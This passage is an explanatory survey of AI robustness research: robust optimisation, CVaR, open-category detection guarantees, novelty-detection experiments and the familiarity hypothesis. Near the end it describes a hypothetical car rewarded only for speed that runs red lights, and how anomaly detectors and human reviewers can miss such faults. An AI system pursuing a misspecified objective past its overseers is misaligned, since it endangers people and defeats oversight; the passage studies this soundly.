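In robust optimisation, the planner commits to a plan and an imagined opponent then changes the numbers in the model to make the plan turn out as badly as possible. If δₐ is the change to a, and so on for the other numbers, the planner solves

max over x₁, x₂ of min over δ of J(x₁, x₂; δ)

subject to

(a + δₐ)x₁ + (b + δ_b)x₂ ≤ r + δ_r,

(c + δ_c)x₁ + (d + δ_d)x₂ ≤ s + δ_s,

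each δ within its own permitted range, and

Σ|δᵢ| ≤ B.

The last line is the budget. Without it, the adversary can set every number to its worst value at once, which Dietterich warned often leads to very poor plans. If each crate might weigh up to 20 kg more than its expected 100 kg, an adversary with no budget makes them all weigh 120 kg, and the robot can load only eight. With a total budget of 60 kg, it can load nine, because 900 + 60 is less than 1,000.

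Engineers can solve the problem for several values of B to see what they give up for robustness. The robot loads ten crates if B is 0, nine if B is anything up to 100 kg, and eight if B is larger. In many cases, the extra caution adds little computing time. As long as linear constraints define the permitted ranges, the problem is still a linear program, which computers solve easily.

The plan is guaranteed to respect the limits only if the real errors stay within the ranges and the budget. The mathematics doesn't determine how large B should be, so engineers have to judge that from experience, and a bad guess makes the plan either wasteful or unsafe. The adversary can also change only the numbers in the formula, such as a crate's weight. The formula has no term for acid, so the guarantee doesn't cover a crate that leaks acid onto the cable.

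### Regularisation as protection against shifted data

Regularisation penalises a model's complexity, usually because a simpler model is less likely to overfit. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for one kind of classifier, using this penalty is also exactly equivalent to playing a game against an adversary with a limited budget.

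A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a straight boundary. For an input x it computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and it answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Training uses the hinge loss,

loss(x) = max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0),

where y is the correct answer. The loss is zero when x lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare, and it rises in a straight line as x moves towards the wrong side and beyond. Regularised training chooses w and b to minimise

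c‖w‖ + Σ loss(xᵢ),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the robust version there is no penalty. An adversary instead shifts each training example xᵢ by some amount δᵢ, with the correct answers unchanged, and the classifier has to minimise

the worst case of Σ loss(xᵢ − δᵢ), where Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

Xu and his co-authors showed that these two quantities are equal for every choice of w and b. Shifting an example by a distance d changes its score by at most ‖w‖ × d, so it raises the loss by at most that amount. With a total budget of c, the adversary can therefore add at most c‖w‖ to the loss. It can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because every further shift in the wrong direction adds to the loss. If ‖w‖ is 2 and the budget is 0.5, the worst case and the penalty each add 1.

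Dietterich liked this result because it gives a meaning to the strength of the penalty, which engineers usually set by trying several values on held-out data. According to the theorem, choosing the strength means choosing how much disturbance the classifier should withstand.

The theorem assumes that no straight boundary separates the training data perfectly, because the equality holds only if the adversary has a misclassified example to shift. If a straight boundary does separate the data, the adversary may use up part of its budget before causing any loss. The penalty is then an upper limit on the damage, which is still safe but more cautious than necessary. This matters in practice because many support vector machines use kernels, mathematical devices that allow curved boundaries, and with some common kernels the training data are always separable. With kernels, the adversary also makes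 its shifts in an abstract space defined by the kernel, where their size is harder to interpret.

The budget covers the whole training set, so a small shift to every image can exceed it. If fog shifts each of 10,000 images by 0.01, the total is 100, and a classifier whose budget is 10 has no guarantee. Earlier researchers had let the adversary shift every example by the full amount at once. Xu and colleagues objected that this multiplies the penalty by the number of examples and makes the classifier far too conservative when the disturbances are ordinary noise. They were probably right about noise, but fog affects every image in the same way, and people who deploy a vision system somewhere new worry about that kind of change.

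Xu and colleagues also pointed out that the standard penalty treats disturbances in every direction as equally likely. If the actual disturbances mostly go in one direction, a different penalty would protect against them better. They suggested estimating that direction by splitting the training examples in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

They then used the same reasoning to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data. If the training and test examples come from the same source and there are enough of them, nearly every test example has a training example of the same class close by. The test set is then a slightly shifted copy of the training set, and the guarantee applies to most of it. A sofa on the road has no training example close by, so the guarantee does not cover it.

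The theorem covers support vector machines, whereas the advances in vision and speech that Dietterich described came from deep neural networks. He claimed the equivalence only for the linear case. The theorem supports the general idea that penalties and robustness are related, but it does not guarantee that the networks in a self-driving car are robust.

### Caution as protection against wrong probabilities

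A classifier makes one prediction at a time, but a self-driving car or a surgical robot has to act over many steps. Researchers often model such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and chooses an action, and the probability of moving to each new state depends on both. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions.

Most researchers look for the policy with the highest average reward. Dietterich pointed out that this can be a poor aim. A conservation plan may do well on average even though the species dies out in a quarter of the trials. He proposed maximising CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, instead. In his illustration, switching to the policy with the best CVaR raised the average of the worst 10 percent of results from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up many of the best results.

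If policy A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while policy B always gives 7, a planner who cares only about averages chooses A, which averages 9. A more cautious planner might compare the policies by CVaR at α = 0.2, the average over the worst 20 percent of outcomes. For A, half of those outcomes are zeros and half are tens, so its CVaR is 5. B's is 7, so this planner chooses B.

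Now suppose the planner cares only about averages but doubts the model. An adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 5, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. It raises the chance of getting nothing from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves a 0.5 chance of the payment of 10 and lowers the average for A to 5. The cautious planner reached the same average because the adversary's maximum multiplier, 5, equals 1 ÷ 0.2.

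| Worst fraction α | Adversary's budget 1/α | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

A planner who is confident that the true chance is no more than three times the 10 percent figure can therefore choose A, but otherwise B is safer.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the two calculations agree for tasks with many steps. Their adversary may multiply the probability of each move from one state to the next. Along any path through the task, the product of its multipliers must be no more than a budget η. The theorem is

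CVaR at level 1/η = the worst average result that an adversary with budget η can cause.

The multipliers along a path combine into one multiplier for the whole path, between 0 and η. The adversary does the most damage by giving the full η to the worst paths and 0 to all the others. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the paths that get η are exactly the worst 1/η of outcomes. The expected result is then the average over that fraction, which is the definition of CVaR. The proof deals with whole paths, so the adversary must be able to base each multiplier on everything that has happened so far.

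The budget makes the adversary much weaker than one that can use the full factor at every step. With a budget of 5, it can multiply the probability of one bad move by 5, or of two bad moves by about 2.2 each. If it could apply the factor of 5 at each of ten steps, it could make a single path almost ten million times as likely. Plans that guard against an adversary without this limit tend to be extremely cautious. But the budget poorly describes the errors of a model that is wrong everywhere. If a robot's wheels slip twice as often as its designers believed, ten slips in a row are about a thousand times as likely as the model predicts, and a budget of 5 does not cover them.

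Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to cross a map of 3,312 squares with 80 obstacles. They computed one policy for the best average and another for the best CVaR, with α at 0.11, equivalent to a budget of about 9. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times. The average policy failed in over 120 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On its successful runs, the CVaR policy performed only about 4 percent worse.

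That is a large gain in safety for a small sacrifice, but the theorem does not fully explain it. On the original map, the model gives a crash in an empty square a probability of zero. Moving an obstacle into that square makes a crash possible, and multiplying zero by any number cannot represent that change. The cautious policy probably did well because a route that keeps away from the obstacles on the map also keeps away from obstacles that have moved by one square.

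The same paper contains an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, but the proof that it does so was wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gave a simple counterexample in which the algorithm misses the best policy, however finely it divides the levels of risk. In the real problem, engineers fix a policy before the adversary decides how to spend its budget. The algorithm in effect reverses this order and lets the policy depend on a decision by the adversary that it could never observe. Its estimate can therefore be better than any real policy achieves. By 2023, other researchers had built on the algorithm, including for planning the movements of automated vehicles.

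The equivalence is still valid, and Hau and colleagues confirmed that the underlying calculation is correct for evaluating a policy that is fixed in advance. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found that the calculation can still go wrong for policies that change how cautious they are along the way. They also constructed a task in which no single policy of that kind is best at every level of risk, and advised engineers to train a policy for the specific level they want. Dietterich relied only on the equivalence, so his conclusion that acting conservatively gives some robustness still holds. But a mathematical guarantee depends on its proof being correct, and eight years passed before a counterexample to this proof appeared.

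### What no multiplier can reach

Suppose that policy B, the safe one, also carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, and that its designers gave this disaster a probability of zero. The true average for B is 0.99 × 7 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −3, but the model still gives B a value of 7 at every level of caution. An adversary with a budget of 5 can raise the chance of disaster only to 5 × 0, which is 0, and a budget of a million gives the same result. Godbout and Durand explicitly state that because the changes are multiplications, they affect only events whose probability is above zero.

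In this example, caution makes things worse. A planner who maximises the average chooses A and gets 9, while one worried about errors in the model chooses B because it looks safe, and suffers the disaster. Even the most extreme caution would not help, because as α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome possible under the model, which for B is still 7.

It also would not be enough for the designers to think of the disaster. If they put its probability at one in a million, an adversary with a budget of 5 would raise that to five in a million and lower B's figure from 7 to about 6.995. To reach the true 1 percent, the adversary would need a budget of 10,000. An adversary that adds to probabilities instead of multiplying them could raise one from zero, but only for an outcome already in the model. These guarantees therefore cover only known unknowns whose probabilities the designers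 have estimated roughly correctly.

Robust inference has the same limit, because a diagnostic system using it still cannot identify a disease missing from its list. Researchers can either reason with a range of distributions or treat a model's probabilities as uncertain and assign probabilities to them. Exact calculation is rarely feasible with either method, although sampling gives usable approximations for the second.

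The adversary in these theorems is hypothetical. Researchers use it to represent errors in a model, and they decide beforehand which numbers it may change and by how much (the budget B). A system that searches for ways to satisfy its own objective is a different problem, because that search really takes place and has no such limit. In the formula for robust optimisation, the system's search is the "max" and its objective is J. If J is misspecified, a larger B does not correct it. A car whose objective is to reach the airport as soon as possible could allow for wet roads and faulty sensors and still run every red light, with a better chance of arriving early. Engineers could let the adversary change J as well, but they would need to know roughly how J might be wrong. The theorems that Dietterich cited therefore do not address alignment researchers' worry about objectives whose faults nobody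 has noticed.

### A guarantee for unknown classes

Dietterich's group came closer to addressing the unknown unknowns with a theorem about the open category problem, which concerns objects like the sofa. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) sought to guarantee that a detector would catch a chosen share of such objects, for example 95 percent. The five authors included Dietterich and Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The Future of Life Institute partly funded the research.

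Their example was a laboratory that identifies insects from streams. The laboratory has a clean collection, which contains only species the classifier was trained to recognize. It also has a mixed collection, straight from the water, in which some specimens belong to new species but nobody has labelled which ones. As in the scheme for the car, a detector trained on the clean collection flags every specimen whose anomaly score is above a threshold τ.

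The scientists can measure the false alarm rate directly, by counting how many specimens in the clean collection score above τ. They cannot measure the missed alarm rate in the same way, because they have no collection of specimens that they know to be new. But they can work it out. Let s be the share of new specimens in the mixed collection, and let F(τ) be the fraction of a group that scores no higher than τ. The mixed collection is just a blend of familiar and new specimens, so

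F_mixed(τ) = (1 − s) × F_familiar(τ) + s × F_new(τ).

The scientists can measure F_mixed and F_familiar. If they also know s, they can solve for the only unknown:

F_new(τ) = (F_mixed(τ) − (1 − s) × F_familiar(τ)) ÷ s.

Suppose that 10 percent of the specimens in the mixed collection are new. At some threshold, 60 percent of the familiar specimens and 54.5 percent of the mixed ones fall below it. Then F_new is (0.545 − 0.9 × 0.60) ÷ 0.1, or 0.05. The detector misses 5 percent of the new specimens, and scientists can calculate this without identifying any of them. The detector also wrongly flags 40 percent of the familiar specimens. From 1,000 mixed specimens, a scientist would have to examine 455, of which 95 would be new and 360 familiar.

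The guarantee holds for any detector, but it is worthless with a bad one. If the scores were random, catching 95 percent of the new specimens would mean flagging 95 percent of the familiar ones too. The theorem limits how many new specimens are missed, while the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the detector.

The scientists also need a great deal of data, because the formula divides by s and so magnifies every error in measurement. If they measured 55 percent instead of 54.5, they would conclude that the detector misses 10 percent of new specimens, twice the true figure. Liu and colleagues calculated how large each collection has to be:

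n > ½ × ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − p))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − s)/s)².

Here ε is the extra share of new specimens that the laboratory will accept missing because its data are limited, and p is the chance that the guarantee fails because the collections happen to be unrepresentative. The guarantee is called "PAC", for "probably approximately correct", because it allows for both. If both are 0.05 and the laboratory aims to miss 5 percent of the new specimens, it can be 95 percent sure of catching at least 90 percent of them. It needs about 315,000 specimens in each collection if a tenth of the mixed collection is new, and about 35 million if only a hundredth is.

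Liu and colleagues found in tests that the formula considerably overstates how much data the method needs. Even so, the required number grows with the square of 1/s, so it becomes very large for rare dangers. If one road image in 10,000 showed something that a car's classifier had never learned, the formula would require about 350 billion images in each collection. Missing a larger share of new objects may be acceptable when they are that rare, but Liu and colleagues noted that this does not hold if a single missed object could be a serious threat.

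Scientists usually don't know s exactly, but they may have a reasonable idea from experience, or they can inspect part of the mixed collection. They should guess high. Suppose that the true share is 10 percent but the laboratory assumes 20. At the same threshold, it calculates (0.545 − 0.8 × 0.60) ÷ 0.2 and concludes that the detector misses 32.5 percent of new specimens, when the true figure is 5. It therefore lowers the threshold until the calculated figure is 5 percent, which brings the true figure below 5 percent. If it had assumed 9 percent, the formula would have given slightly less than zero, as though the detector missed nothing, and the laboratory might have raised the threshold and missed more.

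Guessing high is safe only if the detector is "admissible", which means that at every threshold at least as many familiar specimens as mixed ones fall below it. In other words, new specimens must tend to score higher, and the researchers saw little hope for a detector without that property. Guessing high also raises the false alarm rate. In their tests, overstating the share s by one percentage point or less raised it by 1 to 34 percentage points. They had not found a way to estimate s that was certain to err on the high side without overshooting by much.

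The theorem also assumes that future specimens of new species come from the same population as those in the mixed collection. Their share of the catch may change. If new species made up 30 percent of next year's catch instead of 10, the detector would still miss only 5 percent of them. But if a different species arrived that closely resembled a familiar one, its scores would be like those of the familiar insects, and about 60 percent of its specimens would fall below the threshold. The laboratory could not foresee this from last year's data. The guarantee covers only classes that are unknown to the classifier but already present, unlabelled, in the sample. That may be enough for a stream whose insects change slowly. It does not cover a sofa that falls onto a road where no camera has ever recorded one, or an object that an attacker designs to look familiar. Liu and colleagues excluded deliberate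 attacks and wrote that such settings need some other form of guarantee.

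## Experiments on detecting the unfamiliar

The guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved is only as useful as the detector it relies on, and only experiments can show how good a detector is. Dietterich became interested in detectors partly because of a failure in his own work on stream insects.

### Leaves and twigs in the net

The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies in freshwater streams every year because they indicate how healthy the water is. Field workers net the insects and specialists identify each one at least to genus, which is slow work. Dietterich's group at Oregon State trained a computer vision system to identify the insects from photographs. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich 2024), the slides for a talk reviewing progress since his presidential address, reports that entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species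 or groups of related species). The classifier was about 90 percent accurate.

But a net also collects leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the classifier could only label things as one of its 54 taxa, so it would have counted a leaf as an insect. Scientists use these counts to work out which pollutants are in the stream.

The group tried letting the classifier abstain when its confidence was low. At the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the missed alarm rate, that shared rate, called the equal error rate, was more than 20 percent. Dietterich called this unacceptable. At 20 percent, a system sorting 900 familiar specimens and 100 other things would throw out 180 of the familiar specimens and count 20 of the other things as known insects.

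The failure comes from discriminative training, in which a classifier learns only to tell the known classes apart. For each class k it computes a score ℓₖ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The sum runs over the known classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever is in the picture, and nothing is left over for "none of these". Training also gives the classifier no reason to keep information it does not need to choose among the classes. Garrepalli (2022) pointed out in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that this choice takes very little information. Six binary digits are enough to pick one of 54 taxa, and they may not capture the details that distinguish a leaf from a mayfly.

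Low confidence is an unreliable sign of novelty because it mostly shows that an image lies near a boundary between two known classes. An image of a leaf may lie far from every boundary, well inside the region for some mayfly, and the classifier would then label it confidently. Engineers could instead use generative training, which models what the images of each class look like, so that a leaf would be improbable under every class. But most people train a classifier for accuracy on the known classes, and Dietterich noted that discriminative training has repeatedly given better accuracy there.

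Deep neural networks had the same weakness, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes as unsolved. Rejecting images with low probabilities helped somewhat, but not against "fooling images", which are made to produce a confident wrong answer.

### Two letters and a growing forest

Dietterich's group then tried a separate anomaly detector on a standard dataset of letters. They trained it only on As and Bs and tested whether it could tell new As and Bs from the letters C to Z.

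They used an isolation forest, which cuts the training data at random, one feature at a time, until every example is on its own. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. If d is the average number of cuts a point needs and c is the number expected for a collection of that size, the anomaly score is

2^(−d/c).

A point that needs the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores about 0.71.

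The isolation forest did better than conformal prediction, the method Dietterich's grant project started with. But to keep the missed alarm rate below 5 percent, the group had to accept a false alarm rate of 50 percent. A car with those error rates would detect nearly every unfamiliar object, such as a sofa, but would also pull over for half of the ordinary ones.

More training data did not solve the problem, and in one test it made the problem worse. According to project notes that Kumar reproduces, the team tested a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. As they gave it more examples of the known classes, it became very confident that objects from unknown classes belonged to known ones. They saw a similar effect when they showed figures from the computer game NetHack to a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and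 vehicle. The notes describe the forest's results as "terrible" but give no numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. The effect is plausible because extra examples of A and B make a classifier more confident about the boundary between them but contain no information about C. Dietterich's rough formula, in which error falls as data grows, applies only when new inputs come from the same source as the training data.

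The team also found that anomaly detectors needed only about 500 to 2,000 examples to learn, and that their performance then began to decline. The team had a theory to explain the quick learning but was still studying the decline.

Detection is easier if the system can wait to collect several inputs. It can then compare the latest k inputs with the k before them and test whether the two groups differ. A laboratory could use this method to notice that the insects in a stream have changed since last month. The delay makes the method unsuitable for a self-driving car, which has to react to the first unfamiliar object, such as a sofa in the road.

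### Searching for confident mistakes

An anomaly detector can catch a mistake only if the input looks odd. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and two colleagues, including Horvitz, set out to find mistakes that a model makes with high confidence, even on inputs that look normal. They called these confident errors "unknown unknowns", whereas Dietterich used the term for the parts of the world missing from a model that lead to such errors.

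Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. An anomaly detector may find nothing unusual about the image, because white fur was common in the training pictures.

To find such errors, the researchers ask for the true labels of a limited number of items, chosen in five steps:

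1. They collect the items that the model has confidently placed in one class, such as "cat". In their tests the confidence had to exceed 0.65.
2. They divide these items into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and give each group a short description.
3. They ask for the true label of one item from each group.
4. From then on, they choose the group with the highest value of u + b, where u is the average payoff from that group so far and b is a bonus for groups they have rarely sampled.
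5. They stop when the budget runs out. In the tests, it covered 20 percent of the items.

Each question earns 1 if it finds an error and 0 if the label is correct, minus 0.2 times the cost of asking. If each question costs 1, one that finds an error gains 0.8 and one that doesn't loses 0.2. A group is therefore worth searching as long as more than a fifth of its remaining items are errors.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best. Unlike slot machines, the groups run out. Once the search has found every white dog in a group, that group's good record no longer helps the search. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore gave old results less weight as a group shrank, so a result from when a group held 100 items counts half as much once 50 are left.

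They tried the method on film reviews, factual or opinionated sentences, Amazon reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. Their grouping concentrated the errors. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread over the groups, was 32 to 37 percent lower than when they shuffled the items among groups of the same sizes. On the pictures, many of the search's questions were about white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few were about white cats, which the classifier usually got right. The search also came closer to the payoff of an ideal search than any alternative they tried. Two of the alternatives selected the items least like the training data, a simple form of anomaly detection. They did worse even though they used the training data, which the new method does not need.

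These conditions favoured the method. The true labels seem to have come from the data sets, not from people answering live, so they contained none of the mistakes that hired labellers make. The method also assumes that errors cluster, and in three of the four data sets Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the clusters by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The Amazon test was more natural, since they trained models on electronics reviews and tested them on book reviews. On that test, an existing bandit algorithm chose among the groups slightly better than theirs did.

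The method is an audit that people carry out on a batch of items already collected. A carmaker could use it to find that its vision system makes errors on white lorries, but it would not make a car brake for one. Horvitz and his colleagues nevertheless addressed a danger that Dietterich's detectors were likely to miss, because every part of the white dog is familiar.

### Dietterich's verdict in 2024

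By 2024, Dietterich had concluded that existing methods for detecting novelty "perform poorly with deep learning". He based this partly on Garrepalli's experiments at Oregon State with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Garrepalli trained networks on 80 classes and tested whether detectors could pick out images from the other 20.

Researchers usually report such results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random new input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The isolation forest scored 0.51. Local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours, scored 0.44, so it rated new images as slightly more ordinary than familiar ones. The best simple method, which treated an image as unusual if its largest logit was low, scored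 0.72.

The largest logit does better than the largest probability, which scored about 0.67, perhaps because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, an image with logits of 6 and 3 and another with logits of 3 and 0 both get a probability of 95 percent for the first class, even though the first image matched that class much more strongly.

An AUROC of 0.72 is still far below what a safety system needs. If the scores of new and familiar images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC, set to miss only 5 percent of new images, will wrongly flag about 79 percent of familiar ones. Across the tests that Dietterich reviewed, the largest logit achieved AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.91. Even at 0.91, the detector would wrongly flag about 40 percent of familiar images under the same assumptions.

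Garrepalli also tested how much a better score could help. Using the features that the network had learned from the 80 known classes, he trained a detector on the right answers, which no real system would have. It reached about 0.80. When he first trained the network on all 100 classes, the figure rose only to about 0.82, so the remaining errors must come largely from the network design, the tiny images or the detector he used. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four new ones, the largest logit scored 0.78, while a detector trained on the answers reached 0.91 with the same features. Those features therefore contained a good deal of information about novelty that the ordinary scores did not capture.

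Another approach is to give a system a second task that it should fail on strange inputs. In 1992 a self-driving van called NavLab used a network that predicted the steering angle and also reproduced the camera image. If it reproduced the image badly, the steering angle was probably unreliable too. Dietterich remarked that very few people can get the deep-learning version of this to work, because a powerful enough network learns to reproduce any image.

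### The absence of the familiar

Outlier detection works well on simple measurements. A botanist who knows two species of iris by the lengths of their petals and sepals will notice a third whose petals are much shorter. But in a deep network, new images tend to lie in the middle of the data. Training pulls each known class away from the centre into its own cluster, and most new images stay near the centre because they activate fewer of the network's features. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports a test in which images of known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, and images of new classes had about six.

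From this they drew the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that when a network detects a new object by its low logits, it is mainly responding to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. On this view, a network never trained on elephants flags one because the elephant's head fails to activate features learned from other animals, and the trunk and tusks contribute nothing.

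They tested the idea by blurring objects in photographs. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including sofas, to use as new objects. For each photograph, they made a copy with the object blurred and the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, the feature depended at least partly on the object. They could then sort the features by whether blurring weakened or strengthened them, and by whether the features counted for or against a class.

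Next they examined 857 photographs of new objects. In almost every case, the differences in the novelty score came from features that count in favour of a class and respond to something being present on the object. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, these features lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical known image. Features that count against the class and normally respond to something being absent lowered it by another 1.1. All the others together contributed less than 0.2.

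This is good evidence for the hypothesis, although part of the result follows from the design of the classifier. A logit is a weighted sum of features that the network learned from known classes, so it has no term for a feature absent from those classes, such as a trunk. Dietterich and Guyer agreed that the finding was unsurprising in retrospect. They compared it with a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical lines were almost blind to horizontal ones.

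They also derived predictions from the hypothesis, which is a stronger test. If it is right, the largest logit should beat methods that measure distance using every feature, because the logit depends only on the features that matter for each class. They compared the largest logit with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of the nearest known class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.

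| Test | Known classes | New classes | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | 6 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

They also predicted that hiding part of a familiar object would make it look unfamiliar. When they blurred the familiar objects and left the unfamiliar ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van could therefore set off a false alarm.

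The opposite error, missing an unfamiliar object, is more dangerous. A familiar object activates its usual features whatever is next to it, so if a picture contains both a lorry and an unfamiliar sofa, the lorry keeps the largest logit high and the system misses the sofa. Dietterich and Guyer suggested finding each object first and scoring it separately, which helps only if the system picks out the sofa as an object. They also called for detectors of image regions that look interesting but activate few known features.

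In 2024 Dietterich gave an even simpler example. A classifier trained to recognise elephants would still label a winged elephant as an elephant, because the wings would not reduce the evidence from the rest of the animal. This illustrates the theory and is not a test result, but it shows what such detectors are likely to miss. He concluded that systems will need some measure of distance, or a model of which features normally occur together, to notice something added to a familiar object.

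New classes that resemble known ones cause similar trouble. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake such classes for known ones with high confidence. In the table above, the hard ImageNet test uses new classes that are close in meaning to the known ones, and the largest logit does worse on it. Insects are difficult for the same reason, since a new mayfly species looks much more like a known mayfly than a leaf does.

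### Better classifiers and larger models

If these detectors measure familiarity, a network that has learned better features should detect novelty better. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that this is generally true. Across the standard benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting new ones. The correlation was weaker on ImageNet, where they compared very different network designs, at 0.88 for the hard test and 0.63 for the easy one. They also trained an ordinary classifier longer and on more varied images, then used its largest logit to detect new classes. This beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks.

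Training on extra classes also helps a network detect unfamiliar ones. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the same ten plus 80 more. They tested both on ten classes that neither had seen, using only the logits of the original ten. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. The Mahalanobis method still reached only 0.59 with the network trained on 90 classes.

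This result bears on the last of Dietterich's eight ideas, expanding the model. In his address he wrote that existing systems fail mainly because "they have a model of almost nothing". As remedies, he could point to hand-built collections of common-sense facts and the knowledge graphs behind web search. By 2024, he credited foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast general collections of text or images, with "revolutionary improvements in learned representations". He expected a system built on one to represent nearly everything its designers knew about. A Onewheel, a motorised board that balances on a single wheel, would still be new to the system, but its features should distinguish the board from everything else on the road. He warned that what such models learn may be unreliable.

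Larger models also make novelty harder to test. Vaze and colleagues noticed that one network, a vision transformer, did not follow their general trend, and that it had been trained earlier on some of the supposedly new categories. Researchers can seldom be sure that a class is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet, so a high score may show only that the class was in the training data.

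High scores can also come from an easier test. In much research on "out-of-distribution" detection, the new images come from a different collection than the familiar ones. Garrepalli noted that a detector might then succeed by picking up differences in how people took or processed the pictures. *SpHOR* (2025) also separates this task from open-set recognition, in which the detector has to find new categories while the classifier still labels the known ones correctly. A high score on the first kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find new categories within the same collection.

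In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published a benchmark for the reverse problem, recognising a familiar object in poor conditions. They added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to ordinary test photographs and measured whether classifiers still named the objects correctly. A good result means that a car can recognise a pedestrian in fog, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the car would flag a sofa as unfamiliar.

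Dietterich's portfolio idea has succeeded most clearly outside vision. SATzilla, which chooses among logic solvers, first runs two quick ones for a few seconds each. If both fail, it computes 48 features of the problem and uses a learned classifier to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time. SATzilla solved 92 percent of the problems, while a perfect chooser would have solved them all. Image classifiers that vote on what an image shows cannot verify their answer as a logic solver can, and they may all have learned similar features from the same photographs. Dietterich and Guyer expected only modest gains from combining networks unless the networks learned to represent images in different ways.

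### Familiar inputs and a wrong objective

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would do little to fix misspecified goals. The anomaly score A(x) depends on the input and the training data, not on the system's objective. A car rewarded only for arriving quickly will speed on a dry road with ordinary traffic, where every image is familiar and the detector flags nothing. Dietterich told Kumar that the big risk in future AI is that "we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing."

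A detector can still help when a wrong objective leads a system into unusual situations. Kumar describes Dietterich's plan for robots and cars: before acting, the system uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead. If the detector rates a predicted state as unfamiliar, the system takes a safety action and asks a person for help. If a car were about to speed up to 125 mph, the model would predict a state that hardly ever occurs in normal driving, and the detector could prevent the acceleration.

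Whether this works depends on the detector's training data. A detector trained on careful human driving will flag 125 mph as unfamiliar, but one trained on practice runs in which the car earned rewards for speed will not. The detector also cannot distinguish a bad plan from an unusual good one, such as swerving onto an empty verge to avoid a child. And it may not flag a car running a red light at 30 mph, because cars regularly cross junctions at that speed.

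The search that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed has an advantage here, because it compares what a system does with what a person says it should have done. The classifier that sorted cats from dogs by colour met its training objective perfectly, since colour gave the right answer for every training picture. Its makers wanted it to recognise the animals whatever their colour, and they could discover that it didn't by comparing its label for a white dog with a person's. The same approach could expose a car that runs red lights, if somebody reviews a sample of its journeys. It fails when the reviewer cannot see the fault, as with the passenger who gives the ride full marks after sleeping while the car was speeding.

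## Human oversight in accidents and incidents

Someone supervising a car from the driving seat may have only seconds to respond, unlike someone who reviews its journeys afterwards. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz warned about the handover from machine to person in shared autonomy. Their example was an airline pilot taking over from an autopilot, and a footnote cited a flight that nearly crashed into the Pacific in 1985.

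### Flight 006

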